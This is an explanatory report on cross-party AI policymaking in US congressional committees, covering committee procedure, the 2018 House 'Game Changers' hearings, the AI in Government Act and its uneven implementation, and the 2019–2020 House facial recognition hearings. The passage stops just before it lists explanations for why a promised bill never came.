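# Bipartisan AI coalitions in US congressional committees before and after ChatGPT

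## How committees work and how cross-party support is measured

The United States Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, which leave most of the detailed work of writing federal law to committees. Each committee covers particular subjects and has members from both major parties, the Republicans and the Democrats, in roughly the same proportions as the whole chamber. From 2018 on, several committees took up artificial intelligence (AI). They questioned officials and executives, published reports and drafted bills, sometimes with support from both parties and sometimes from only one. Members of both parties form a bipartisan coalition when they back the same concrete step, such as a report, a bill or a vote.

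OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that made AI a household subject within months, on 30 November 2022. To judge whether it changed how the parties work together on AI, readers need to know how committees turn discussion into legislation and when the majority party can act without the minority.

### From hearing to law

Congress works in numbered two-year terms. The 115th Congress, for example, ran from January 2017 to January 2019. If a bill doesn't become law by the end of its Congress, its sponsors have to introduce it again and start over.

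*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes how a bill usually reaches a committee. A member introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The House can refer one bill to several committees, each of which works only on its own part, while the Senate nearly always picks one. The committee's chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides which bills get any attention, and most get none. The ranking member leads the minority side and often works closely with the chair, but does not control the agenda.

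If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses make short statements and members take turns asking questions. A hearing draws the attention of colleagues and the press to a problem, but a bill can advance without one, and many hearings are not about a bill. The committee formally acts on a bill at a markup, a meeting where it amends the bill and votes on whether to report it to the full chamber. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect to win. They usually can, because the majority party held between 55 and 58 percent of House committee seats in every Congress from the 115th to the 119th, according to a Congressional Research Service count. A united majority can report a bill without minority votes, so any minority votes for it are informative about cross-party support.

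A bill can pass the House by two main routes. Under a special rule, which the Rules Committee writes and the majority's leaders largely control, it needs a simple majority. Most bills instead go through "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting. Neither party held close to two-thirds of the seats in this period. Even in the 115th Congress, when Republicans held 55.4 percent of the House, a suspension vote with all 435 members voting needed 290 votes, at least 49 of them from Democrats. Passage under suspension is thus decent evidence of support in both parties, though the House often takes such votes by voice, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

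The minority can block most bills in the Senate because a simple majority usually cannot end debate. Blocking a bill by refusing to let debate end is called a filibuster. Senators can overcome it through cloture, a vote to limit debate that needs three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes. Sixteen senators must first sign a motion, and the vote usually comes two days of session later. Most bills face this 60-vote requirement twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and once on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. The largest majority of the period was 53 seats, so every contested bill needed at least seven votes from the other side. The main exceptions to the 60-vote requirement are nominations and budget measures.

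The 60-vote rule is under pressure. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported in August that President Donald Trump wanted Senate Republicans to abolish the legislative filibuster to pass a voter ID bill. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Democrats are divided over reforming it. They will hold 56 seats from January 2027 and, unless they change the rule, will still need four Republican votes for most bills.

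Once both chambers pass identical text, the president can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which Congress seldom reaches.

Cloture takes days of floor time even when 60 senators agree, so leaders will not use it for a modest measure about, say, how agencies buy software. Unanimous consent is quicker, but a single senator can refuse it. Sponsors therefore attach small measures to must-pass bills, which Congress passes every year whatever else happens. They usually choose the spending bill or the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. Senate rules make this easier because in most circumstances an amendment need not concern the subject of the bill it amends. House rules are stricter, but a special rule can waive them. Once a measure is attached, an opponent can defeat it only by getting it removed in negotiations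 or by voting against the whole bill.

When an AI measure is attached to a larger bill, the final vote is weak evidence of support for that measure. A senator who votes for the National Defense Authorization Act may never have read the AI provision in it.

### Oversight committees and the committees for one field

Two committees oversee agencies across the government. The House committee is now named Oversight and Government Reform, but this report calls it "House Oversight" because its name has changed three times since 2018. According to LegBranch's *House Committee On Oversight and Government Reform*, its remit covers the spending and operations of all federal agencies, as well as government information technology, including data standards, cybersecurity and privacy. Its Senate counterpart is the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC), which calls itself the Senate's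 chief oversight committee in its *History*. HSGAC handles bills on the Department of Homeland Security, contracting, the civil service and the efficiency of agencies generally.

Both committees also write laws, but mostly ones that bind the government, such as rules on what agencies may buy, whom they may hire and what they must publish. Rules for companies fall mainly to committees with their own subject areas. The commerce committees handle consumer products and much of technology, the judiciary committees handle courts, crime and civil rights, the armed services committees write the NDAA, and the House Science Committee covers research. These committees also hold oversight hearings, because every committee oversees the laws in its area. An AI hearing at Judiciary may look the same as one at House Oversight, but the two committees can produce different kinds of bills.

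### A scale of support

Seven steps, from talk to practice, serve as a common measure for committees with such different powers.

1. Agreement at a hearing: members of both parties voice the same concern.
2. A joint report: leaders of both parties put their names to the same findings or recommendations.
3. Sponsors from both parties: at least one Republican and one Democrat back the same bill text.
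4. A committee vote carried by both parties: the committee reports the bill with votes from each side. The tally matters, since one stray vote and a unanimous committee both fit the description.
5. Floor passage: the House or the Senate passes the bill.
6. Enactment: the measure becomes law, alone or inside a larger bill.
7. Implementation: agencies do what the law tells them to do.

A measure can skip steps. For example, a rider on the NDAA may become law without its own markup or floor vote. A halt at step four doesn't prove opposition, because many reported bills never get floor time. The last step happens mostly outside Congress, in agencies that answer to a president who may not share the sponsors' aims.

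Members of both parties can raise the same concern at a hearing without supporting the same bill. Suppose an agency uses software to flag benefit claims as likely fraud, and a committee summons its director. A Republican and a Democrat both ask how often the software is wrong, and both say the public cannot trust it until the agency has an answer. A reporter could fairly write that the parties agree. But the Republican wants software that catches more fraud, while the Democrat wants a person to review each flagged claim before payments stop, so there may be no bill that both would support.

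Research on hearings in general shows a similar pattern. For *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) collected transcripts of 16,130 hearings from the 108th to the 117th Congress and trained a language model to predict a questioner's party from the text of the question, with names removed. The model was right 59 percent of the time, against about 52 percent for always guessing the more common party. It beat that baseline by only about two percentage points in House Oversight, a committee known for its partisan fights, and by about three in HSGAC. In Veterans' Affairs and House Armed Services, where the parties share broad goals, it beat the baseline by roughly eleven and eight points, respectively.

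The parties' wording was therefore similar where conflict is fierce and distinct where cooperation is common. The paper suggests that in House Oversight the parties may differ in whom they target rather than in how they ask questions. The test is crude because it measures phrasing, and a better model might detect more, but the results give little reason to infer a coalition from the wording used in a hearing.

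### Ways of framing AI

A framing is the account of AI, as a problem or an opportunity, that a committee uses to justify acting. Four of them recur.

In the government efficiency frame, AI is a tool that could make agencies faster and cheaper, or a purchase they might mishandle. This vocabulary predates the debate about AI. In *Comer Welcomes New and Returning Members to the Oversight Committee* (2025), the aims stated by James Comer, the Republican chair of House Oversight, were to "improve the efficiency and effectiveness of the federal government" and to tackle waste, fraud and abuse, but he was not talking about AI. A typical argument about AI would be "Agencies are still working through paper backlogs that this technology could clear in weeks."

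Under the security framing, AI is a source of national strength or a weapon in the hands of an adversary, usually China. A member might say, "If we do not lead in this technology, Beijing will."

The civil rights framing concerns people whom automated decisions treat unfairly, through discrimination, surveillance or the lack of any way to appeal. A typical statement is something like "No algorithm should deny someone a job or a loan because of their race."

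Catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would gravely harm a whole society or humanity. People most often apply this framing to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A typical argument is that a company should have to show, before releasing a model, that the model cannot help someone build a biological weapon.

Child protection fits none of these four categories neatly, but it appears often enough in hearings and bills to need a fifth. One example is the statement that "No parent should have to compete with a chatbot for their child's trust."

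Members can support the same bill but frame it differently. For example, a Republican looking for duplicate contracts and a Democrat worried about biased software could both support requiring agencies to publish a list of their AI systems. Conversely, two members who both talk about security can want incompatible policies.

A bill's framing also tends to correlate with the committee that handles it. House Oversight leans towards efficiency and Armed Services towards security because those are their jobs. If efficiency bills attract both parties, the cause might be the efficiency argument, or it might be that rules for agencies provoke less opposition than rules for companies. Comparing two committees that took up the same subject under different framings helps a little to separate these explanations.

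### Party control and the before-and-after problem

The table draws on the Senate's record of party division, the Congressional Research Service's *House Standing Committee Chairs and Ranking Members* (2026), and HSGAC's list of its chairs. R stands for Republican and D for Democratic.

| Congress | Years | House | Senate | White House | House Oversight chair | HSGAC chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
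| 115th | 2017–2019 | R | R | Trump (R) | Trey Gowdy (R) | Ron Johnson (R) |
| 116th | 2019–2021 | D | R | Trump (R) | Elijah Cummings, then Carolyn Maloney (D) | Ron Johnson (R) |
| 117th (ChatGPT released 30 November 2022) | 2021–2023 | D | D, on the vice president's tie-breaking vote | Biden (D) | Carolyn Maloney (D) | Gary Peters (D) |
| 118th | 2023–2025 | R | D | Biden (D) | James Comer (R) | Gary Peters (D) |
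| 119th | 2025–2027 | R | R | Trump (R) | James Comer (R) | Rand Paul (R) |

ChatGPT was released about five weeks before the 117th Congress ended. When the 118th opened in January 2023, Republicans took control of the House from Democrats, and House Oversight had a new chair with different priorities. Any change in that committee's work on AI between 2022 and 2023 therefore has at least two possible causes that occurred almost together. Two years later, the presidency and the Senate also changed parties. This especially affects oversight, because a committee questions a president of its own party differently from one of the other party.

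Divided control also distorts the count of bipartisan bills. When each party holds one chamber, as in the 118th Congress, a bill that only one party wants has almost no chance of becoming law, so members who want to pass one have to find partners in the other party. A rise in bipartisan bills after ChatGPT might therefore reflect divided control rather than anything to do with chatbots. A party that holds the House, the Senate and the presidency can still fall short of the votes it needs. USAFacts gives the example of 2017, when Republicans held all three and their health care bill failed in the Senate.

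Congressional attention to AI was also rising well before ChatGPT, the supposed starting point. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) found that mentions of AI in the Congressional Record more than tripled between the 115th and 116th Congresses.

The cleanest before-and-after comparison is probably HSGAC from the 117th to the 118th Congress. ChatGPT arrived in between, while the chair, the Senate majority and the president stayed the same, though the ranking member changed from Rob Portman to Rand Paul. Republicans also controlled the House, Senate and presidency in both the 115th Congress, before ChatGPT, and the 119th, after it. By the 119th, however, the two committees had new chairs and the Republican share of House seats had fallen from 55.4 to 50.6 percent. Comer became ranking member of House Oversight in July 2020 and its chair in 2023, so his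 handling of AI can be compared across the two roles.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, as MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026) reported, so from January they will choose the chairs of both oversight committees while Trump remains president.

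## The 2018 House hearings on AI and the AI in Government Act

In 2018 the House Oversight subcommittee on information technology held three hearings on AI under the title "Game Changers". Its chair, Will Hurd, was a Texas Republican with a degree in computer science, and its ranking member, Robin Kelly, was an Illinois Democrat. In September they signed a joint white paper. By their count, Congress had held only six hearings on AI up to then, including the subcommittee's three.

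The AI in Government Act, which deals with how federal agencies use AI, became law in December 2020. It covers some of the same subjects as Hurd and Kelly's paper, but neither of them sponsored it and HSGAC's report on the bill does not cite the paper, so it would be a stretch to credit them with the law.

### Three hearings

Hurd and Kelly opened the first hearing, on 14 February, with different concerns. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), Hurd calls dominance in AI "a guaranteed leg up" in geopolitics and economics. He said he was most excited about using AI inside the government to protect infrastructure, make better decisions and serve citizens for less money. Kelly talked about the shortage of women and of Black and Hispanic workers in the technology industry, and about software used in decisions on loans, benefits and bail. Her main example was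 an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that risk scores consulted by some judges wrongly marked African Americans as high-risk about twice as often as white people.

The witnesses mostly asked for research funding, open data and light regulation. Amir Khosrowshahi of the chipmaker Intel asked Congress to open government data to researchers, spend more on basic science and regulate with "a light touch". Ian Buck of NVIDIA, whose chips train most AI systems, also asked for research money and open data, and wanted every major agency to adopt AI. He said AI could reduce waste such as the $144 billion in improper payments that agencies had made in one year. When Kelly asked how much the government should spend on research, no witness had a figure, though Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research centre, eventually said "much more than China".

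The sharpest disagreement was about transparency. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued that people should be able to see what kind of data an AI system learned from, and that the system should be able to explain its decisions. Etzioni thought it would be a mistake to write this into law. He asked which diagnostic system you would want for your child, a transparent one that is 80 percent accurate or an opaque one that is 99 percent accurate. He preferred rules for particular applications, such as self-driving cars or talking toys, to rules for AI as a field.

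Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked all four witnesses how long it would be before a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Khosrowshahi said 20 years or more, Buck said decades, and Isbell joked that it would happen the day after he died. Etzioni expected machines to fool people "much sooner" but thought true human-level intelligence was at least 20 to 25 years away.

The second hearing, on 7 March, was about the government's own use of AI. In his *Opening Statement*, Hurd (2018) said his first objective was to make dealing with the government faster, cheaper and more secure. Keith Nakasone of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and technology for other agencies, described a pilot in which software checked vendors' offers against government databases, a job that required contract officers to read dozens of pages across several systems.

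The third hearing, on 18 April, came closest to addressing rules for companies. Weeks earlier, news had broken that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Kelly said consumers needed new protections, whether from Congress or industry. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher then at Harvard, agreed that companies were falling short and said an organisation that cannot protect data should not collect it. Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, wanted flexible, light regulation.

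Jack Clark of OpenAI addressed ethics, the workforce, and measurement and forecasting in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018). At the hearing, he said the technology was moving too fast for existing regulatory tools, but he asked for shared norms among developers rather than new regulation. He also wanted the government to measure AI capabilities as they developed, as a kind of early warning system.

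Darrell Issa, a California Republican, raised two ideas with the panel. The first was to control exports of AI, as the government does with satellites. Clark doubted this could work, because AI runs on consumer hardware and uses mathematics that teenagers learn at school. The second was to limit the liability of companies that follow agreed best practices. Shapiro welcomed this, but Buchanan warned that Congress might protect practices that were not yet good.

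### The white paper

Hurd and Kelly published their findings on 25 September 2018. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) explains that Republican and Democratic staff had met experts together, which is fairly unusual because each party's committee staff works for its own members. The joint report is the second step on the scale of support.

Hurd emphasized efficiency at the hearings, but it is a minor theme in the paper. There, he and Kelly mainly argued that the United States could lose its lead in AI, above all to China. They noted that China's spending on research and development had grown by 200 percent between 2000 and 2015, and that the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, expected it to exceed U.S. spending in 2018. These figures cover all kinds of research, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. Hurd and Kelly worried that an authoritarian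 country in the lead would gain a decisive advantage in cyberattacks and would not restrain its use of autonomous weapons. Their main recommendation was a steady increase in federal research spending, but they did not specify an amount.

They then took up four challenges.

They cited differing estimates of the risk automation posed to jobs. An Oxford study had put 47 percent of US employment at risk, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found a high risk for about 14 percent of jobs across its members. They recommended more training and more consultation with employers and unions.

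On privacy, they asked agencies to review existing law and update it where necessary. This was much milder than the new protections Kelly had called for in April.

They partly sided with Isbell on bias, and recommended that agencies at every level of government make sure the algorithms they use for consequential decisions about people are "accountable and inspectable". This would cover a court's risk scores or a welfare office's fraud software, but not a bank's lending model. The recommendation avoids most of Etzioni's objection because the government would be setting conditions only for its own tools.

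On malicious use, they described more effective cyberattacks, fake videos, and stickers that could trick a self-driving car into misreading a stop sign. They advised the government only to consider such harms and prepare for them.

They were cautious about regulation and praised the hands-off policy towards the internet that a Democratic president had pursued in the 1990s. They said regulators should first ask whether an existing framework already covers a risk, and change or add to it only if it does not. Like Clark, they wanted a way to measure AI systems, but they treated a widely accepted standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products as a condition for new rules rather than raising it as a warning. They did not include Issa's ideas about exports and liability.

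All of this concerned narrow AI, systems that do one specific task such as translating text or recognising images. Hurd and Kelly defined general AI as a system that can move between tasks by reasoning, and relied on Etzioni's testimony that such systems had not been developed. This fairly reflected what they had heard, as Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, had also told Hurd that more general systems were "probably decades" away. But it meant that the paper left out catastrophic risk, although Buchanan had warned the subcommittee that researchers had "barely scratched the surface" of AI safety. A little over four years later, OpenAI, Clark's former employer, released ChatGPT, a single system that could write, translate and program.

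The paper also asked others to act, since the subcommittee could not raise research budgets or rewrite privacy regulations itself. One request was met quickly when a bill to open government data, which the House had already passed, became law in January 2019.

### How the AI in Government Act became law

The AI in Government Act dealt only with the government's own use of AI. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced it in the Senate on 8 May 2019 with two Republicans, Cory Gardner and Rob Portman, and the Democrat Kamala Harris. The same day, Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, introduced a House version with Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican who was prominent in House Oversight's facial recognition hearings.

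HSGAC took up the Senate bill on 6 November 2019. Portman and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, offered a replacement text, and the committee approved it by voice vote in a batch with other measures. Eight Republicans and five Democrats were present. Little can be inferred from the voice vote except that nobody objected strongly enough to demand a count.

Portman and Peters's replacement text dropped three provisions of the original bill, as a comparison of the two in the U.S. Senate's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2019) shows. The original would have created an advisory board with two seats for groups that defend civil liberties, privacy and civil rights, had GSA study the ethical and legal effects of the government's AI, and had agencies hold public hearings on their plans. They left in an instruction that federal guidance should protect civil liberties, privacy and civil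 rights, and should help agencies find and reduce discrimination. In its report, HSGAC gave no reason for the cuts. A Republican and a Democrat proposed them together, so one party did not simply strip out the other's priorities.

House Oversight marked up the bill on 19 December 2019, and the full House took it up on 14 September 2020 under suspension of the rules. The Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) contains the whole debate, in which three members spoke, all in favour. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, led with an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that automation could save the government up to $41 billion a year. He also said that President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI had not done enough to make agencies accountable, and that this bill would. Carolyn Maloney, the Democratic chair, spoke of the pandemic, America's competitive edge and citizens' constitutional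 rights. McNerney said that agencies' plans would have to address privacy, although the House text had dropped the word from the list of things the guidance must protect. The bill passed by voice vote.

The House bill then stalled in the Senate. LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), a record of the bill's progress, shows it on the Senate calendar on 15 September with no further action. Congressional leaders later put the act into the year-end spending law, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, which Trump signed on 27 December 2020. Because the Senate never voted on the act separately, the sponsorship, committee vote and House debate are the better evidence of cross-party support.

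The act gave work to three central offices:

- GSA had to run an AI Center of Excellence, which would bring experts together, publish information about agencies' AI projects and advise on purchases.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), through which the White House supervises agencies, had to send every agency a memorandum on acquiring and using AI. It had 270 days, and had to publish a draft for comment first. Each agency then had 180 days to post a plan for following the memorandum, or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to.
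- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the civil service, had to identify the skills that AI jobs need, create or update an official job category for them, count the people already doing such work and forecast how many more agencies would need.

### What agencies did with it

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), the Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho split the AI in Government Act and two of Trump's executive orders on AI into 45 requirements, then searched public sources for proof that each had been carried out. Where a requirement was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt. They did most of the searching in October and November 2022, so the results describe the government just before ChatGPT. A less complete version appeared in 2022 as Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*.

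They could confirm about 27 percent of the requirements as done and 16 percent as not done. For the remaining 58 percent they could not tell. The act did worse than the orders. All four of its requirements with deadlines had lapsed, which made up four of the seven confirmed failures in the whole study. (The headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" in the study's summary table are the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

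| Responsible | Requirement | Deadline | Status in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | AI Center of Excellence | None | Done |
| OPM | Plan and timeline for its work on AI jobs | May 2021 | Not done |
| OMB | Memorandum on acquiring and using AI | October 2021 | Not done |
| Agencies | Public plans to follow the memorandum | April 2022 | Not done |
| OPM | Job category and workforce estimate | July 2022 | Not done |

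The agencies' failure was partly OMB's fault, since they could hardly plan to follow a memorandum that OMB had not issued. The one success was GSA's center, which the agency had set up in October 2019, more than a year before the act became law.

Agencies also failed to follow the executive orders in other ways. One order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans on AI, and only 5 of the 41 agencies that probably fell under it had done so. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. The other order required agencies to list their uses of AI. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies with a known use of AI, 23 had published no list.

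Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions about which agencies and software the rules covered. Their evidence fits that explanation but does not prove it, because they saw only public documents and counted trivial and important requirements equally. They also had little data from outside AI for comparison, so agencies may be just as slow to carry out other laws. They suggested that officials may also put less effort into policies they do not expect to last, which could matter here because the act became law less than a month before Joe Biden replaced Trump.

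OMB issued its memorandum in March 2024, about two and a half years late, under both the 2020 act and an order from Biden. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 percent of 35 large agencies had published either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI, the two options the act had offered. The paper compares this with the 12 percent that had published the earlier plans on regulation. Compliance did improve, but the comparison overstates the improvement because the earlier figure included small agencies. Of all 266 agencies in the new study, 55 had published a plan or a statement.

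### Why the parties agreed

A simple explanation for the act's bipartisan support is that it cost almost nothing and put no burden on any company. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, estimated that the act would cost around $2 million a year, for four or five new employees and a website. It gave the same figure for the House version in *H.R. 2575, AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020). HSGAC concluded in its report on the Senate bill, *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), that the bill had "no regulatory impact" and imposed no mandates on the private sector. Even a member who doubted the promised billions in savings would have had little reason to oppose it.

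At the hearings, members of both parties raised ideas that would have affected companies directly, from consumer privacy protections to export controls. The joint white paper dropped these ideas or reduced them to a review of existing law, and its firmest language about algorithms applied only to governments. Its one expensive recommendation, more research money, named no sum and did not commit members to a vote.

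Still, the parties agreed on more than saving money. Cloud, a Republican, defended the bill partly as a check on how agencies use AI. Gardner did too. A press release archived by Vote Smart, a nonprofit that collects politicians' statements, describes the bill as a way to make the government's use of AI "ethical and accountable". The act kept civil rights language that guided officials but dropped provisions that would have given outside groups a seat or a chance to be heard. It is impossible to tell whether the sponsors objected to the scrutiny or only to holding more meetings.

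This one act is not enough to tell whether the efficiency argument itself won any support, because the bill was also cheap and did not regulate companies. Neither Hurd and Kelly nor the act's sponsors attempted an efficiency measure that was expensive or regulated companies.

The act's low cost may have hurt its implementation later. CBO's estimate mainly covered GSA's center, which was set up on time, while OMB, OPM and the agencies got new duties with no comparable staffing. Lawrence and colleagues suggested that agencies may see such requirements as "unfunded mandates". But a lack of money probably doesn't fully explain the delays. In the 2025 Stanford assessment, 65 percent of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funds in their latest budget requests, and most large agencies published their plans anyway. By then, OMB had finally told them what to do, and the White House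 was paying attention.

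## The House facial recognition hearings of 2019 and 2020

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a numerical template and compares it with other templates. Some systems compare one face with one photograph, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner. Others search for one face among millions, as police do when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. The AI in Government Act mostly concerned how agencies buy and manage software, but facial recognition can affect anyone who walks past a camera.

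The House Oversight Committee held three hearings on facial recognition. It questioned four critics of the technology and a police veteran on 22 May 2019, and officials from four federal agencies on 4 June. The third hearing, on 15 January 2020, covered commercial use. Members of both parties said Congress should act, and the committee's leaders twice promised a bill, but the committee never voted on one. Its own effort therefore stopped at the first step on the scale of support, agreement at a hearing.

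### Errors by race and sex

Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon could tell whether a face was male or female. She told the House Oversight Committee in May 2019 that the systems misclassified at most 1 percent of lighter-skinned men but, in the worst case, more than 30 percent of darker-skinned women (hearing transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). She blamed unrepresentative data. One data set from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests such software, was 75 percent male and 80 percent lighter-skinned.

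Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching an identity, so these figures don't measure how often police would get the wrong person. A test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) came closer to measuring that. Neema Singh Guliani of the ACLU said that it had used Amazon's software to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 mug shots, for about $12, and got 28 false matches. Of the 28 members, three sat on the committee and about 40 percent were people of color. The Republican Mark Meadows later objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80 percent confidence, which produces many false ones. But Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat and one of the 28, said that 80 percent was Amazon's default setting.

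At the third hearing, Charles Romine, who ran NIST's information technology laboratory, described the agency's tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million images, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020). In some algorithms, false positives, in which the software treats two different people as the same person, were 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for white people. When searching for one face among many, most algorithms made more of these errors with women and African Americans, and the most with African American women. Some of the most accurate algorithms had no such gap.

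Two witnesses replied that such ratios can mislead. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, noted that ten times an error rate of 0.01 percent is only 0.1 percent. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, said that only 4 of 116 algorithms tested on mug shots had a false match rate above 1 percent for any group.

This is a fair point for unlocking a phone but less reassuring for large searches, because a rate of 0.01 percent across ten million photographs would mean about a thousand false matches. Parker answered that police work through a list of candidates and a person decides. But Clare Garvie of Georgetown's law school had testified in May that some officers went straight from a search result to an arrest. She also said that New York police had once searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson to find an unknown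 suspect in a beer theft.

### The FBI's record

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had examined the FBI's use of facial recognition in 2016 and made six recommendations. Three years later five were still open, Gretta Goodwin of GAO told members in June. Her criticisms, in the transcript of the second hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), were about privacy and accuracy:

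- The FBI had been late in publishing two documents that the law requires, one on a system's effects on privacy and one telling the public that the system exists.
- It had tested its own system only for searches that returned 50 candidates, and had not measured how often the candidates were wrong.
- It had not tested the accuracy of the systems that 21 states and two federal agencies ran on its behalf.

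Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who was then ranking member, took Goodwin through these failures one at a time, and she confirmed each.

Kimberly Del Greco of the FBI answered that the Justice Department disagreed with GAO about what privacy law required. She said the FBI had since tested searches of every size and was installing an algorithm that had scored 99.12 percent in NIST's tests. She also insisted that a search gave investigators a lead, not an identification. Goodwin said GAO would not close its recommendations until it had seen the new results. Del Greco reported 152,500 searches of the FBI's own system from fiscal year 2017 to April 2019, but could not say how many arrests or convictions followed.

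Goodwin said the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, almost two for every person in the country. Only 36 million were in the criminal part of the FBI's own database. Most of the rest came from passports and driver's licenses. Del Greco said the FBI could not search the license photographs directly and instead sent a picture to the state, which ran the search. Jordan and the Democratic chair, Elijah Cummings, wanted to know who had agreed to these searches. An elected official had signed the agreement in only one state, Illinois, and the agreements relied on state laws older than the technology.

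### Civil rights and civil liberties

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told the committee in May that surveillance was an issue of both civil rights and civil liberties. Civil rights protect people from unequal treatment, while civil liberties, such as free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches, protect everyone from the state. One party tended to approach surveillance as a civil rights issue and the other as a civil liberties issue.

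Democrats focused on discrimination. Gomez asked colleagues to imagine police drawing guns on a driver whom software had mistaken for a violent felon. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for the District of Columbia, pointed out that African Americans were over-represented in the mug shots that police search, so a system that recognized them less accurately would also search for them more often.

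Jordan argued that unelected officials had built a surveillance system without asking anyone. He cited what he described as the IRS targeting people for their politics, and Peter Strzok, an FBI agent whose text messages had disparaged Donald Trump. Other Republicans worried for gun owners and churches. The FBI answered to a Republican administration at the time, so they were not simply attacking the other party's president. But Republicans' distrust of the FBI was unusually high in 2019 because of its investigation of Trump's campaign, which Jordan cited in June as context for his concern.

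Concerns about police surveillance and racial bias did not divide neatly by party. Cummings, a Democrat, spoke mainly about the 2015 protests in Baltimore after Freddie Gray's death. He had walked the streets there, and police had used facial recognition to find people to arrest. Jordan, a Republican, repeatedly said that the technology's errors fell disproportionately on African Americans.

The two objections to facial recognition call for different remedies. More accurate software would fix much of the problem of unequal error, but it would make surveillance worse. Thomas Massie, a Republican, said in May that he was worried about systems that work all the time. Meadows told the House Oversight Committee in 2020 that he was less afraid of software misidentifying Gomez than of software identifying him correctly and officials misusing the result. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, also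 saw the greater danger in accurate systems, and Buolamwini warned that they could be abused.

For the moment, a pause would have satisfied both camps. Jordan called for a "time out" in May. Meadows said the witnesses had found "the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together" and urged colleagues to start work on legislation.

### A pause or rules, and for whom

Supporters of a pause disagreed about what should end it. Buolamwini wanted to wait for scientific evidence that the technology was mature, while Guliani wanted Congress to decide first which uses, if any, to allow. Ferguson preferred legislation to a pause. He wanted to ban scanning the public without suspicion, and to let police search for a particular suspect only if they met a stricter standard than for an ordinary warrant and took steps to limit the collection of other people's faces.

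Cedric Alexander, the police veteran, did not want a complete halt, though by the end of the May hearing he said one might be necessary if the problems were as bad as the others said. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, defended the software as one tool among many. He compared it to license plate readers and stressed that people, not cameras, make arrests. But he and Jordan opposed running live video of the public through a database. Cummings said the open question was whether to have "an all-out moratorium" while improving the system.

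The parties were further apart on private companies. Ocasio-Cortez asked about Amazon and Facebook using people's faces without consent, and Lynch thought the committee's focus on police was far too narrow. Some Republicans shared the worry, including Michael Cloud, who asked in May about companies having the same power as the government. But Jordan opened the 2020 hearing by saying that he had "no intention of unnecessarily hampering technological advancement in the private sector". He thought the urgent task was to rein in the government.

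Any rule for companies would also have run into a dispute over enforcement. Guliani praised an Illinois law that requires consent for the use of biometric data and lets people sue companies that break it. Castro wanted a federal privacy law that would override state laws and give individuals no right to sue, arguing that lawsuits would raise costs for businesses and then for consumers.

Nearly everyone could accept telling the public how the government was using facial recognition. Buolamwini had asked in May for a requirement that agencies, and organizations with federal funding, disclose their use of the technology. Jordan said in 2020 that Congress lacked even this basic information and that he was working with Democrats on a bill to get it.

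### Why the promised bill never came

A law looked likely in 2019. Jake Laperruque of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a consensus forming on safeguards such as requiring warrants and limiting facial recognition to serious crimes, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. In January 2020 Carolyn Maloney, the new chair, said the committee would introduce and mark up a bill "in the very near future". Five explanations for why the effort failed are plausible, though some have more evidence than others.

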